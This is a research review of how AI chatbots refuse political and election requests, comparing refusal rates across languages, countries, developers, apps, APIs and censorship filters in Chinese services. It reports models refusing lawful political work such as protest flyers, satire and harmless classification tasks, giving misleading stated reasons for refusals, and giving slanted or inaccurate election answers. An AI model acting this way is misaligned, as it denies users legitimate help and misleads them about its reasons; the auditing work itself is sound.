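Early chatbots sometimes refused political questions more in one language than another. Urman and Makhortykh, cited by Noels and colleagues, compared ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Bing Chat across languages. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and Bing Chat would judge the truth of political statements. Both answered almost all the English prompts, but Bing Chat gave either no answer or a nonsensical one to 14% of the Russian prompts and 10% of the Ukrainian ones. Its refusal rates were probably lower than these figures because they include the nonsensical replies.

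Google introduced a much broader restriction for the 2024 elections. Gemini responded to election questions with a preset message that it was still learning how to answer them and a suggestion to use Google Search, according to Firstpost's *Google bans Gemini AI from responding to election related queries*. Google later extended the restrictions to other AI products, including the AI summaries in its search results.

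*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Gemini, which restricts answers about elections, answered only 2% of prompts on the topic. ChatGPT answered most of them but made mistakes, such as saying that no member state makes voting in EU elections compulsory, when Belgium does. The study argues that chatbots should restrict answers on critical topics unless developers have other effective safeguards.

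*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that in 2024 Claude 3 Haiku often declined to predict Kamala Harris's favourability and referred users to nonpartisan sources, but gave predictions for Donald Trump. The researchers suspect deliberate safeguards. Another possible reason is that Anthropic released the model in March 2024, months before Harris became the Democratic candidate.

### What chatbots do with election questions in 2026

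American companies now present their chatbots as a source of election information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT provides voting locations, registration deadlines and live results. Richardson (2026), a vice president at Google, announced similar features for Gemini in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, but did not say whether the 2024 restriction still applies to other election questions.

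Companies still restrict some political work. OpenAI bars users from using its products to create campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, although campaigns may use them for internal briefings and everyday writing. The rule governs what users may do, and OpenAI's announcement of it doesn't report how often ChatGPT refuses such requests.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of the company's models on 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for help with campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The models therefore refused almost none of the legitimate requests, but Anthropic chose the prompts and judged which responses were appropriate.

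Independent tests show more variation, especially when users ask for advice or opinions:

- Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the questions.
- University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes chatbots that recommended Danish parties to fictitious voters, favouring some parties far more than others.
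- Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that five models gave voting recommendations in an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election.
- McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found chatbots recommending candidates before the American midterms. According to a summary of that NPR story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), four of the five chatbots that NPR tested produced lists of candidates when pushed.

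These results fit the view in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) that most developers discourage political answers without blocking them completely. In 2024, for example, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked directly.

A chatbot can also avoid answering by giving only links. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, found that Google AI began doing this around 2 February, more often for election questions than for others. The organisation attributes such format changes partly to commercial pressure, so they aren't necessarily a safety measure. Links to an official election website may help a voter more than an incomplete answer.

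The main argument for refusing is still that chatbots can give inaccurate answers. Bot Mutiny also describes a study of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### Mistral compared with American developers

Mistral is among the most permissive developers in two comparisons of how models handle controversial speech. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts in August and September 2025. The prompts asked for arguments or social media posts on both sides of a dispute, such as whether the ban on Marine Le Pen running for French president threatens democracy.

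The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments. Models from xAI, Meta and Mistral refused least, and Alibaba's refused by far the most. Every model except DeepSeek's complied more often when asked to explain arguments than when asked to write social media posts.

Refusals had fallen since the think tank's similar test in 2024, and some developers report the same trend. Meta said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

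With only 64 prompts per model, one response changes the refusal rate by 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The think tank's overall ranking of "free-speech culture", led by xAI's Grok 4, covers company policies and transparency as well as refusals.

SpeechMap, a volunteer-run project, measures how willing models are to help write controversial speech. Mistral Large 3 scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98%. SpeechMap also ranked 19 developers by their releases over the previous six months, giving the newest the most weight. xAI came first, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. In a later update, SpeechMap moved Mistral into first place and changed its judge model.

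American companies therefore appear near both ends of the ranking, so a developer's country is a poor predictor of how often its models refuse. A company can also change its position quickly. After SpeechMap reported low scores for two versions of Grok 4 Fast, xAI changed the models' standing instructions. One version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% and the other's from 77.9% to 97.9%.

Both projects aim to get AI companies to restrict less speech, so their rankings don't give credit for refusals that prevent harm. A high overall score can also hide refusals on particular subjects. For example, the Oversight Board found American models less willing to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Mistral is the only European developer that The Future of Free Speech tested, so its result can't represent European models in general.

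### Do any refusals follow European law?

Mistral's hate speech rules could follow from French law, or from the same concerns that led American companies to adopt similar bans, and their wording doesn't show which. Its usage policy bans the promotion of hate based on a fixed list of characteristics, including race, religion and disability, while its terms of service give an open-ended list. The Future of Free Speech found that neither Mistral nor the other companies with hate speech rules clearly explained what legitimate aim the rules served.

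Election refusals are a better test because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections. But Google announced its restriction for elections worldwide, and its spokesperson called it a precaution. ChatGPT continued to answer most election questions in the test where Gemini answered 2%, so the law evidently didn't lead every company to refuse.

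Gemini's behaviour also varied greatly within the EU. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) asked it to score political parties, with 24 prompts for each country. Gemini answered 17 prompts about Cyprus, 11 about Germany, 8 about France and only 1 about Poland. Across the 20 countries with reported figures, it answered 139 of 480 prompts (29%). A rule that applies equally throughout the EU can't explain these differences. National laws might explain them, but so might a filter that recognises some parties' names better than others.

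Holocaust denial would be a more direct test, because it is a crime in Germany and France but legal in the United States. The Future of Free Speech excluded illegal content, so its results don't cover Holocaust denial. Even if Mistral's models refused to write it, the reason could be a general ban on hateful content. To distinguish that from the effect of local law, researchers would need to make the same request through the same app from Germany and the United States. If the app refused only in Germany, local law would be a likely explanation. If it refused in both countries, the company might be following German law everywhere or applying its own rules.

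## Does a model refuse more when the same request names another country?

Changing the country named in a request can greatly change how often a model refuses it. When Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models for help with lawful political activity, the models refused 86% of the requests set in China but 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, which makes the cause harder to identify.

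### How minimal pairs work

In a minimal-pair test, a researcher gives the same model two requests that differ only in the country named and compares how often it refuses each.

Suppose one model refuses 50% of requests about country A and 40% of the same requests about country B, while another refuses 15% and 5%. The first model refuses far more overall, but the difference between countries is 10 percentage points for both. Subtracting one country's rate from the other's removes the effect of each model's general tendency to refuse.

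Subtracting one refusal rate from the other works less well when the rates are near 0% or 100%. If a model already refuses 95% of requests about country B, its rate for country A can be at most five percentage points higher, however sensitive that country is.

An average can also hide differences if a model refuses only the A version of some pairs and only the B version of others. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which uses pairs of prompts about international conflicts, therefore counts the pairs in which a model refused exactly one version. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B did so in 12.2% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 3.8%, even though GPT-OSS-120B refused about twice as often overall. Qwen did not refuse the other version of more than half the prompts it refused, compared with fewer than a tenth for GPT-OSS-120B.

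Naming any country may raise the refusal rate. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that would shift power, recorded more refusals when the prompts gave nationalities than when they didn't, in all four types of request. In one type the rate rose from 14.5% to 23.1%, although the researchers had also added country details to the models' standing instructions. For a request about China, the same request about another country or an invented place is therefore a better baseline than a version that names no country.

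Two requests worded the same except for the place they name can differ in how plausible or dangerous they are. Organising a strike is routine in Lyon, but in Guangzhou, where independent unions are illegal, it can lead to arrest.

### One request in three settings

Liu and colleagues wrote requests on 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage, election procedures and rules on public assembly. For each topic they varied three things:

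- **Collective action:** the user wants help either organising other people or writing something alone.
- **Stance:** the user supports or opposes the government's policy.
- **Setting:** the request names two cities in China, two in a foreign democracy or two fictional towns.

This gives 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 requests. In one, a citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. The matching requests instead name Lyon, Marseille and the French government, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale and just "the government". In the version without collective action, the citizen asks for help researching a brief on the same policy for local newspapers.

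The researchers put every request to ten models in English, each in a new conversation. The refusal rates were:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (one from each country) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused at similar rates in the foreign and fictional settings, so naming a place doesn't explain the gap. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, Kimi declined to help and referred the user to official channels.

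All four Chinese models refused more when the setting was China, but they differed in other ways:

| Model | China | Foreign democracy | Difference (points) | Effect of organising others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 | 19 |

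Doubao has the smallest gap between its refusal rates for China and for other countries, but it may not be the least sensitive to China. It refused so many requests about other countries that its gap could not have exceeded 39 points.

The US models' refusals were almost all of one kind. The published rates imply that these models refused about 45% of the requests to organise something in China and almost nothing else. Changing the setting from a democracy to China therefore added about 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones. The difference between these two effects, 39 points, is a better measure of what is distinctive about the Chinese models than the full 62. (The researchers' separate comparison of the two groups on harmful requests was inconclusive.)

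All the foreign settings were democracies, so the experiment can't show whether a model refuses more because a request names its developer's own country or because it names an authoritarian one. Adding requests set in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia would help. If Chinese models refused those about as often as requests set in China, their home country would not be the main reason for the refusals.

### Organising and criticism

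Liu and colleagues also wanted to know whether Chinese models, like China's social media censors, target collective action more than criticism. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models' refusal rates were:

| | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Refusals rose by 27.1 points on average when a request asked for help organising others, and by 15.0 when it opposed the policy. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government, which a rule against criticism alone would not explain.

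The models' refusals only partly match social media censorship. The models refused 42% of requests that criticised a policy without involving anyone else, a kind of speech that social media censors often tolerated. Whether a request involved organising others also made no real difference to how often DeepSeek refused, so the average doesn't describe every model.

To check whether the models avoid organising of any kind, the researchers added 12 non-political requests, such as one for help with a charity book drive. Organising raised refusals of these requests by only about 8 points. The effect therefore appears to be mainly political, but 12 requests and four models are thin evidence. The result is not statistically significant in a test that treats the four models as a small sample.

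The researchers also tested whether the models refuse harmless criticism because they mistake it for organising. They gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the political requests to write something alone as not involving organising, and 99.8% of the requests to organise others as involving it. Yet when asked for actual help in English, these three models had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled as not involving organising.

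An inability to tell the two apart therefore can't explain most of those refusals. But the comparison mixes languages, and "correct" only means that a label matched the one the researchers chose.

Doubao refused to classify requests to organise political activity in China 61 of 72 times. It also refused once when the request was to write alone about China, but never for the other settings or the non-political requests. The subject alone was apparently enough to cause a refusal, even when the task involved no help with the activity.

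### The same requests in Chinese

The effect of organising was almost the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, at about 29 points. The effect of the setting was much smaller. The gap between China and foreign democracies was 18.4 points, compared with 62.2 in English. (Liu and colleagues give the reduction as 42.4 points, slightly less than these two figures imply.)

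This is partly because the models deflected or gave heavily qualified help more often in Chinese (23.0% of political answers, compared with 2.2% in English), especially when the request concerned China. Counting these responses as refusals widens the Chinese-language gap to 32.3 points, still about half the English gap.

The rest of the reduction is harder to explain. When asked in Chinese, the models may refuse fewer requests about China or more requests about other places. The second could happen if a question in Chinese suggests that the user is in China, whatever cities it names. Researchers could test this by stating in the request where the user lives.

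### The Oversight Board's ten jurisdictions

The Oversight Board covered more countries that restrict political speech than Liu and colleagues did, and it asked for criticism more directly. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on ten jurisdictions. The Board calls Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey restrictive because they actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. It calls Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US permissive because they have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

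The Board put different jurisdictions and targets into the same seven request templates. Two templates asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. One asked for an argument justifying violence against the target, and one asked for a limerick depicting that violence. Each jurisdiction had four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. With five repetitions, the design called for 14,000 responses, of which the Board obtained 13,524.

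| Type of request | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Critical material | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 92–94% | 92–94% |

For critical material, the estimated odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions in a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The raw refusal rates of 14% and 34% give an odds ratio of only about 3.2. That ratio is lower because the raw rates average over AI models that refuse often and others that never do, while the statistical model estimates the effect within a given AI model.

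The other two types of request, for violent content and for opinions, showed no significant difference between restrictive and permissive jurisdictions. The models refused nearly all requests for violent content, which left little room for a difference to appear. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer of them, with a rate of 89% for restrictive jurisdictions and 61% for permissive ones. Refusal rates for opinions were equal overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often for permissive jurisdictions and Gemini 3 Pro for restrictive ones.

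The overall gap for critical material comes from only some of the models:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google's two models had very different results, so neither a company's country nor its policy can be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 was cautious in general, refusing nearly a quarter of the requests whichever country they were set in.

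Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. This resembles the effect of organising in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because a flyer is meant to bring people to a protest.

Taiwan is an exception to the pattern because it has strong protections for free speech, yet the models refused requests for critical material about it more often than about any other permissive jurisdiction and one of the restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of these requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 47.5% and 7.5%.

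The Board's Taiwan figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models contradict the overall rates in its text, apparently because some rows of the table are in the wrong order. If the rows are reordered to match the text, DeepSeek-V3 also has a large Taiwan gap (25.0% compared with 2.6%).

### China-sensitive prompts moved to other countries

Another way to compare countries is to take prompts that are sensitive in one and write equivalents for others. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) built PSP, a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half come from a public list of prompts sensitive in China, which a DeepSeek model adapted to the United States, France, Italy, Russia and Israel. The other half are explicit requests that the same model wrote from tweets that X (formerly Twitter) had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India,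 Turkey or Russia.

Many question sets include only what China censors, and the tweets help correct this. They are an imperfect record of state censorship, though, because X removed some of them for breaking its own rules. The researchers also left the tweets out of their comparison between countries, which used only the adapted Chinese prompts.

The first column below shows refusals across all prompts. The last two show scores for the adapted prompts, where a lower score means more refusals.

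| Model | Refusals, all prompts | Score, US versions | Score, Chinese versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Six of the seven models refused the Chinese versions more often than the American ones. The gap is nearly the same for Meta's small Llama model and Alibaba's Qwen. The DeepSeek model in this test is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B after further training by DeepSeek, and it has a gap that the original lacks.

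Yadav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that refusals do not differ between the countries named, mainly because a model that refuses often for one country also does so for the others. That is true, but it only shows that models differ more in how often they refuse overall than in how much the named country affects their refusals. A model that refuses often for every country can still refuse more often for China.

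The larger problem is that the paired prompts differ in more than the country they name. One asks how to "undermine" the One China principle to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. Its French counterpart asks how to "challenge" the EU's authority to strengthen France's claim. Qwen refused the first and answered the second, but the French version is milder and concerns a much less dangerous dispute. Since the list was originally about China, the Chinese versions are probably more pointed overall, which could account for some of the gap in refusals.

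The researchers also tried to separate censorship from safety. They extracted the topics of each prompt and asked the model whether it could answer questions about them. They reasoned that this question is harmless, so any refusal must be censorship. Refusal rates fell sharply, to 4.8% for Qwen, 7.0% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for the DeepSeek model. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 26.7% is unreliable because it excludes the 87% of the model's responses that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

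This test probably misses some censorship, because a model can agree to answer questions about Taiwan and then refuse when asked one. It could also overstate censorship, since some extracted topics may still sound dangerous.

### Does the developer's own country matter?

The evidence that models refuse more requests about their developer's country comes mainly from Chinese models. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, produced all five protest flyers against Donald Trump but none against Xi Jinping. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the US models refused no requests set in foreign democracies, a group that included the United States. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.91 on the French versions of the PSP prompts, close to its scores for other countries.

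*PowerBench* also found that Chinese and American models leaned in the same direction when the researchers swapped the countries in a request. If each group favoured its own country, the two groups would have leaned in opposite directions.

DeepSeek's refusals extend well beyond China. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of prompts about 37 other countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. In the Oversight Board's test, the gap between restrictive and permissive jurisdictions was no larger for DeepSeek's models than for several American ones. But China is only one of the five restrictive jurisdictions, so averaging could hide a strong effect for China.

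DeepSeek-V3 did treat China differently on the opinion questions, but it gave slanted answers rather than refusing. It gave an opinion favourable to the Chinese authorities all 60 times, compared with 61% of the time for Cambodia and 47% for Japan and Thailand.

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that Chinese models treat China differently, because their requests are the most closely matched and the effect is much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. The other results suggest that this difference adds to a sensitivity to China that many models share.

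### Censorship by proxy, or something else?

The Oversight Board warns that its results could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", in which one state's speech restrictions reach users in other countries through a model, whether or not anyone intended this. Board member Nicolas Suzor writes more firmly in *An Export We Don’t Want* that the models are "somehow reflecting" the restrictions of repressive countries.

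The Board says in its report that it cannot determine the cause. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that the findings do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

Models sometimes cite the law when they refuse. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it could not create content that violated Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the king a crime. But a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. Claude Sonnet 4 made every flyer requested against Trump and King Charles, but when it declined to make one against Turkey's President Erdogan, it wrote that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country".

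The results for Turkey also weaken the legal explanation, because they suggest that if these models follow national speech laws, they do so selectively. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced all five flyers against Erdogan. Llama refused all five against each of Xi, the Thai king and the Cambodian king.

**Concern for the user's safety** is one alternative explanation. The flyer request opened with a statement that there was a protest in the jurisdiction, so the user could easily be planning to attend, and a flyer against the Thai king could put a user in Bangkok in prison. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but a model normally receives only the text of a request, not the sender's location.

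The opinion answers offer some support for this explanation. The Oversight Board found that when models advised against protesting, 57% of their rationales mentioned "risk" for restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% for permissive ones. The US models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused requests to organise people in China but helped almost every user who wanted to criticise a policy there on their own, which is usually less dangerous.

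Concern for the user's safety doesn't explain refusals about Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal and common. It also overlaps with censorship by proxy, since the user is in danger only because the state punishes the speech. Either way, someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer about events in China doesn't get one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by stating in the request that the user lives in Australia. If refusals fell sharply, concern for the user's safety would be the more likely cause.

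Learned sensitivity would better explain the results for Taiwan. A model may have learned to treat certain places as controversial because text about them often involves conflict, without anyone deciding that it should refuse. Taiwan's government is freely elected, but the island's status is among the most disputed in the world. The Board thinks weak associations in training data may explain some of the differences, but that later training is more likely to explain the consistent ones.

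**The choice of jurisdictions** also limits what the study can show about law. Refusal rates follow the Board's classification closely, with the restrictive jurisdictions having the four highest rates and the sixth-highest. Only 2 of the 252 possible ways to assign the labels would produce a ranking at least this lopsided, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two groups may also differ in some other way that explains the result.

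The restrictive and permissive jurisdictions differ in many ways besides their speech laws. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive jurisdictions as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free", so the comparison can't separate the effect of speech laws from that of authoritarian government. The Board also chose restrictive jurisdictions that were prominent in debates about content moderation. Models have probably seen a great deal of text about censorship in China and Thailand. They have probably seen much less about censorship in Eritrea or Turkmenistan, so the laws there might have little effect on refusals.

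A stronger test would include places that have some of these features but not others. Germany is a democracy that prosecutes insults to politicians, so frequent refusals to satirise German leaders would suggest that the law affects refusals. If models refused requests about Turkmenistan as rarely as requests about Chile, a place's reputation for censorship would seem to matter more than its laws.

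## How can a filter around the model be told from the model itself?

A researcher can locate a refusal by putting the same question to the same version of a model through its app, its API and its downloaded weights. The app includes all of the company's filters and instructions, and the weights include none. Different results point to different causes:

| App | API | Downloaded weights | Most likely source of the refusal |
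|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | A filter, hidden instruction or search step in the app |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | A filter or hidden instruction that also covers the API |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Training, possibly with a filter as well |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | A different version, different settings, or company instructions that reduce refusals |

If a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the refusal doesn't show how the model would have responded. Researchers can find that out only by running the model's weights without the filter. Outsiders can reach closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini only through the app and the API, so a refusal found in both could come from training or from a filter that covers both.

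Each question also needs several runs on each access path. If a model refuses a question half the time, single runs through the app and the API will disagree half the time, even when nothing differs between them.

### What can spoil the comparison

A plain API request lacks the hidden instructions that apps usually add to a conversation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether adding such instructions to the API makes it behave like the app. They sent each question within seconds to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the matching APIs, with memory turned off and web search turned off where possible. The chatbots still scored 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs on average. For the five models whose hidden instructions had been circulated publicly, adding the circulated copies to the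 API reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

The questions tested accuracy, social bias and flattery rather than political refusals, so the result shows that an app can differ from its API for reasons unrelated to politics. A study of political refusals therefore also needs ordinary questions, to check whether the gap between app and API is larger on the political ones.

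Web search gives the model text from outside its weights, which can change both the answer and the filter's reaction to it. Wang and colleagues couldn't turn search off in Gemini, so they told it not to search. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), an audit of health answers, turned search on in the API for GPT-5.4 to match ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still opened its answers with a short preamble that the API left out.

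Where a model runs can also affect its answers. A commercial host may use a compressed copy or add its own filter, and a researcher's machine may use different default settings from the developer's. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the same release of DeepSeek V3 on the researchers' own servers and through DeepSeek's API. "Soft moderation", which includes evasive, incomplete, heavily qualified and false answers, was 15.2% more common on the researchers' servers. This is a relative difference, like a rise from 20% to 23%. A filter added by the API would be expected to produce the opposite pattern.

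The result doesn't show that the API has no filter. If a response was labeled as both a refusal and soft moderation, the researchers counted it only as a refusal, so an API that refused more often could show less soft moderation. The researchers also used the default settings of their own software and sent each query only once.

Companies can change a model without changing its name, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. Dai and colleagues recorded a change in DeepSeek's responses about Taiwan. A researcher who tested the app in February 2025 and the API in April could have mistaken that change for a difference between the app and the API. Testing both at the same time helps, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders still can't verify that an app and an API use the same version of a model.

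### Is the app more cautious than the API?

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared the web and API versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 during one week in October 2025. They sent 100 sensitive English statements once through each version and then asked several judges which response in each pair was more moderated. The judges disagreed widely:

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
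|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three rows suggest that the web version is more cautious, but for the human annotators the difference was only two statements per model. Even a split as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 for Gemini would occur about one time in eight if the two versions were equally cautious. Claude's figures are too lopsided to be due to chance, but Claude agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier gave the opposite result for Gemini, labelling 89% of the API responses as moderated and 78% of the web responses.

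Length may have influenced some of these judgements, since ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers. The study is weak evidence that the web versions are more cautious. It can't show whether a filter is the reason, because hidden instructions or different settings could have the same effect.

### Blocking in five Chinese services

Researchers can learn more by recording what a service sends to the browser as well as what the browser displays. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues did this for chatbots from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance (Doubao), Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions, and wrote each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, making 240 queries.

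Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every query into each service five times, with web search available and a new chat each time. The researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service to see where each response stopped. They found blocking at three stages:

- **Input:** the service rejects the question before it searches or writes anything. DeepSeek and Kimi send a code that names a content filter, while Qwen sends an error that names the input stage.
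- **Search:** Baidu's chatbot sometimes stopped after announcing a search but before sending any results. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also sometimes sent the results and then blocked the answer before it began.
- **Output:** the model writes some or all of an answer, and the service then cuts it off or replaces it. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model named Xi Jinping, but the user was left with a content security warning.

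The first four columns of figures below count the queries that a service blocked at least once in five runs. The last column counts every block.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | All queries (of 240) | Blocks in 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 504 (42%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 384 (32%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 230 (19%) |
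| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | About 223 (19%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | About 62 (5%) |

(The last two totals are calculated from the published percentages.)

A user who asks once is less likely to be blocked than the 240-query totals suggest. Baidu blocked 78% of the queries at least once but 42% of the attempts. DeepSeek blocked more queries at least once than Qwen did, but the two services blocked about the same number of attempts.

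The researchers chose questions that might trigger censorship, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The services have also changed since March 2025. Input blocking was just as consistent in smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The researchers did not test from mainland China, where the services may block different questions.

### Why input blocks repeat and output blocks vary

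When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at input, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, for example, made 165 input blocks on 33 queries, five for each. Baidu made only one input block and did the rest of its blocking after the input stage.

Output blocks were much less consistent. When each service's queries are counted separately, 349 queries had their output blocked at least once, but only 29 of them (8%) had it blocked in every run.

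An input filter with a fixed rule gives the same result each time a question is repeated, because it checks the same text. An output filter's result can vary because the model writes a new answer in each run by sampling from the likely next words. Only some of those answers may contain a name or phrase that the filter blocks.

If an answer has a probability *p* of containing blocked material, and the runs are independent, then over five runs:

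chance of a block every time = *p*⁵

chance of at least one block = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

If *p* is 50%, the service has a 97% chance of blocking the query at least once in five runs, but only a 3% chance of blocking it in all five. The chance of five blocks reaches 50% when *p* is about 87%. A few questions have a *p* close to that because almost any correct answer contains the sensitive material. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in each language, since the answer nearly always named Xi Jinping.

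Search could add to the variation by giving the model different pages in different runs. DeepSeek answered 22% of queries when it completed a search, compared with 88% when it skipped searching. But the service decides when to search, and it may search more often for sensitive questions, so searching may not be the cause of the lower answer rate.

Filters can also create differences between languages. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at input in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. In a test that used only the app, the model would seem more cautious about those two questions in English, although the filter blocked them before they reached the model.

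### How reliable are the signs of a filter?

**An explicit error code** is the clearest sign of a filter, especially if it names a content filter. A general error is weaker evidence, because services also return errors when a user sends too many requests or connects from an unsupported country. A filter may also block an answer without returning an error code. Baidu and Doubao sent no explicit error when they blocked an answer, so Ablove and colleagues had to combine other clues, such as a pop-up suggesting a new subject.

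A filter may also react to sensitive text in a harmless task. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues wanted Gemini to help judge the responses they had collected, but the API blocked every attempt to have it judge moderation, citing safety reasons.

**Text that vanishes after display** shows that the model had at least begun to answer. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as their complete ones, so most of the text had already reached the user's computer. A program that saves only the final page would record these answers as ordinary refusals.

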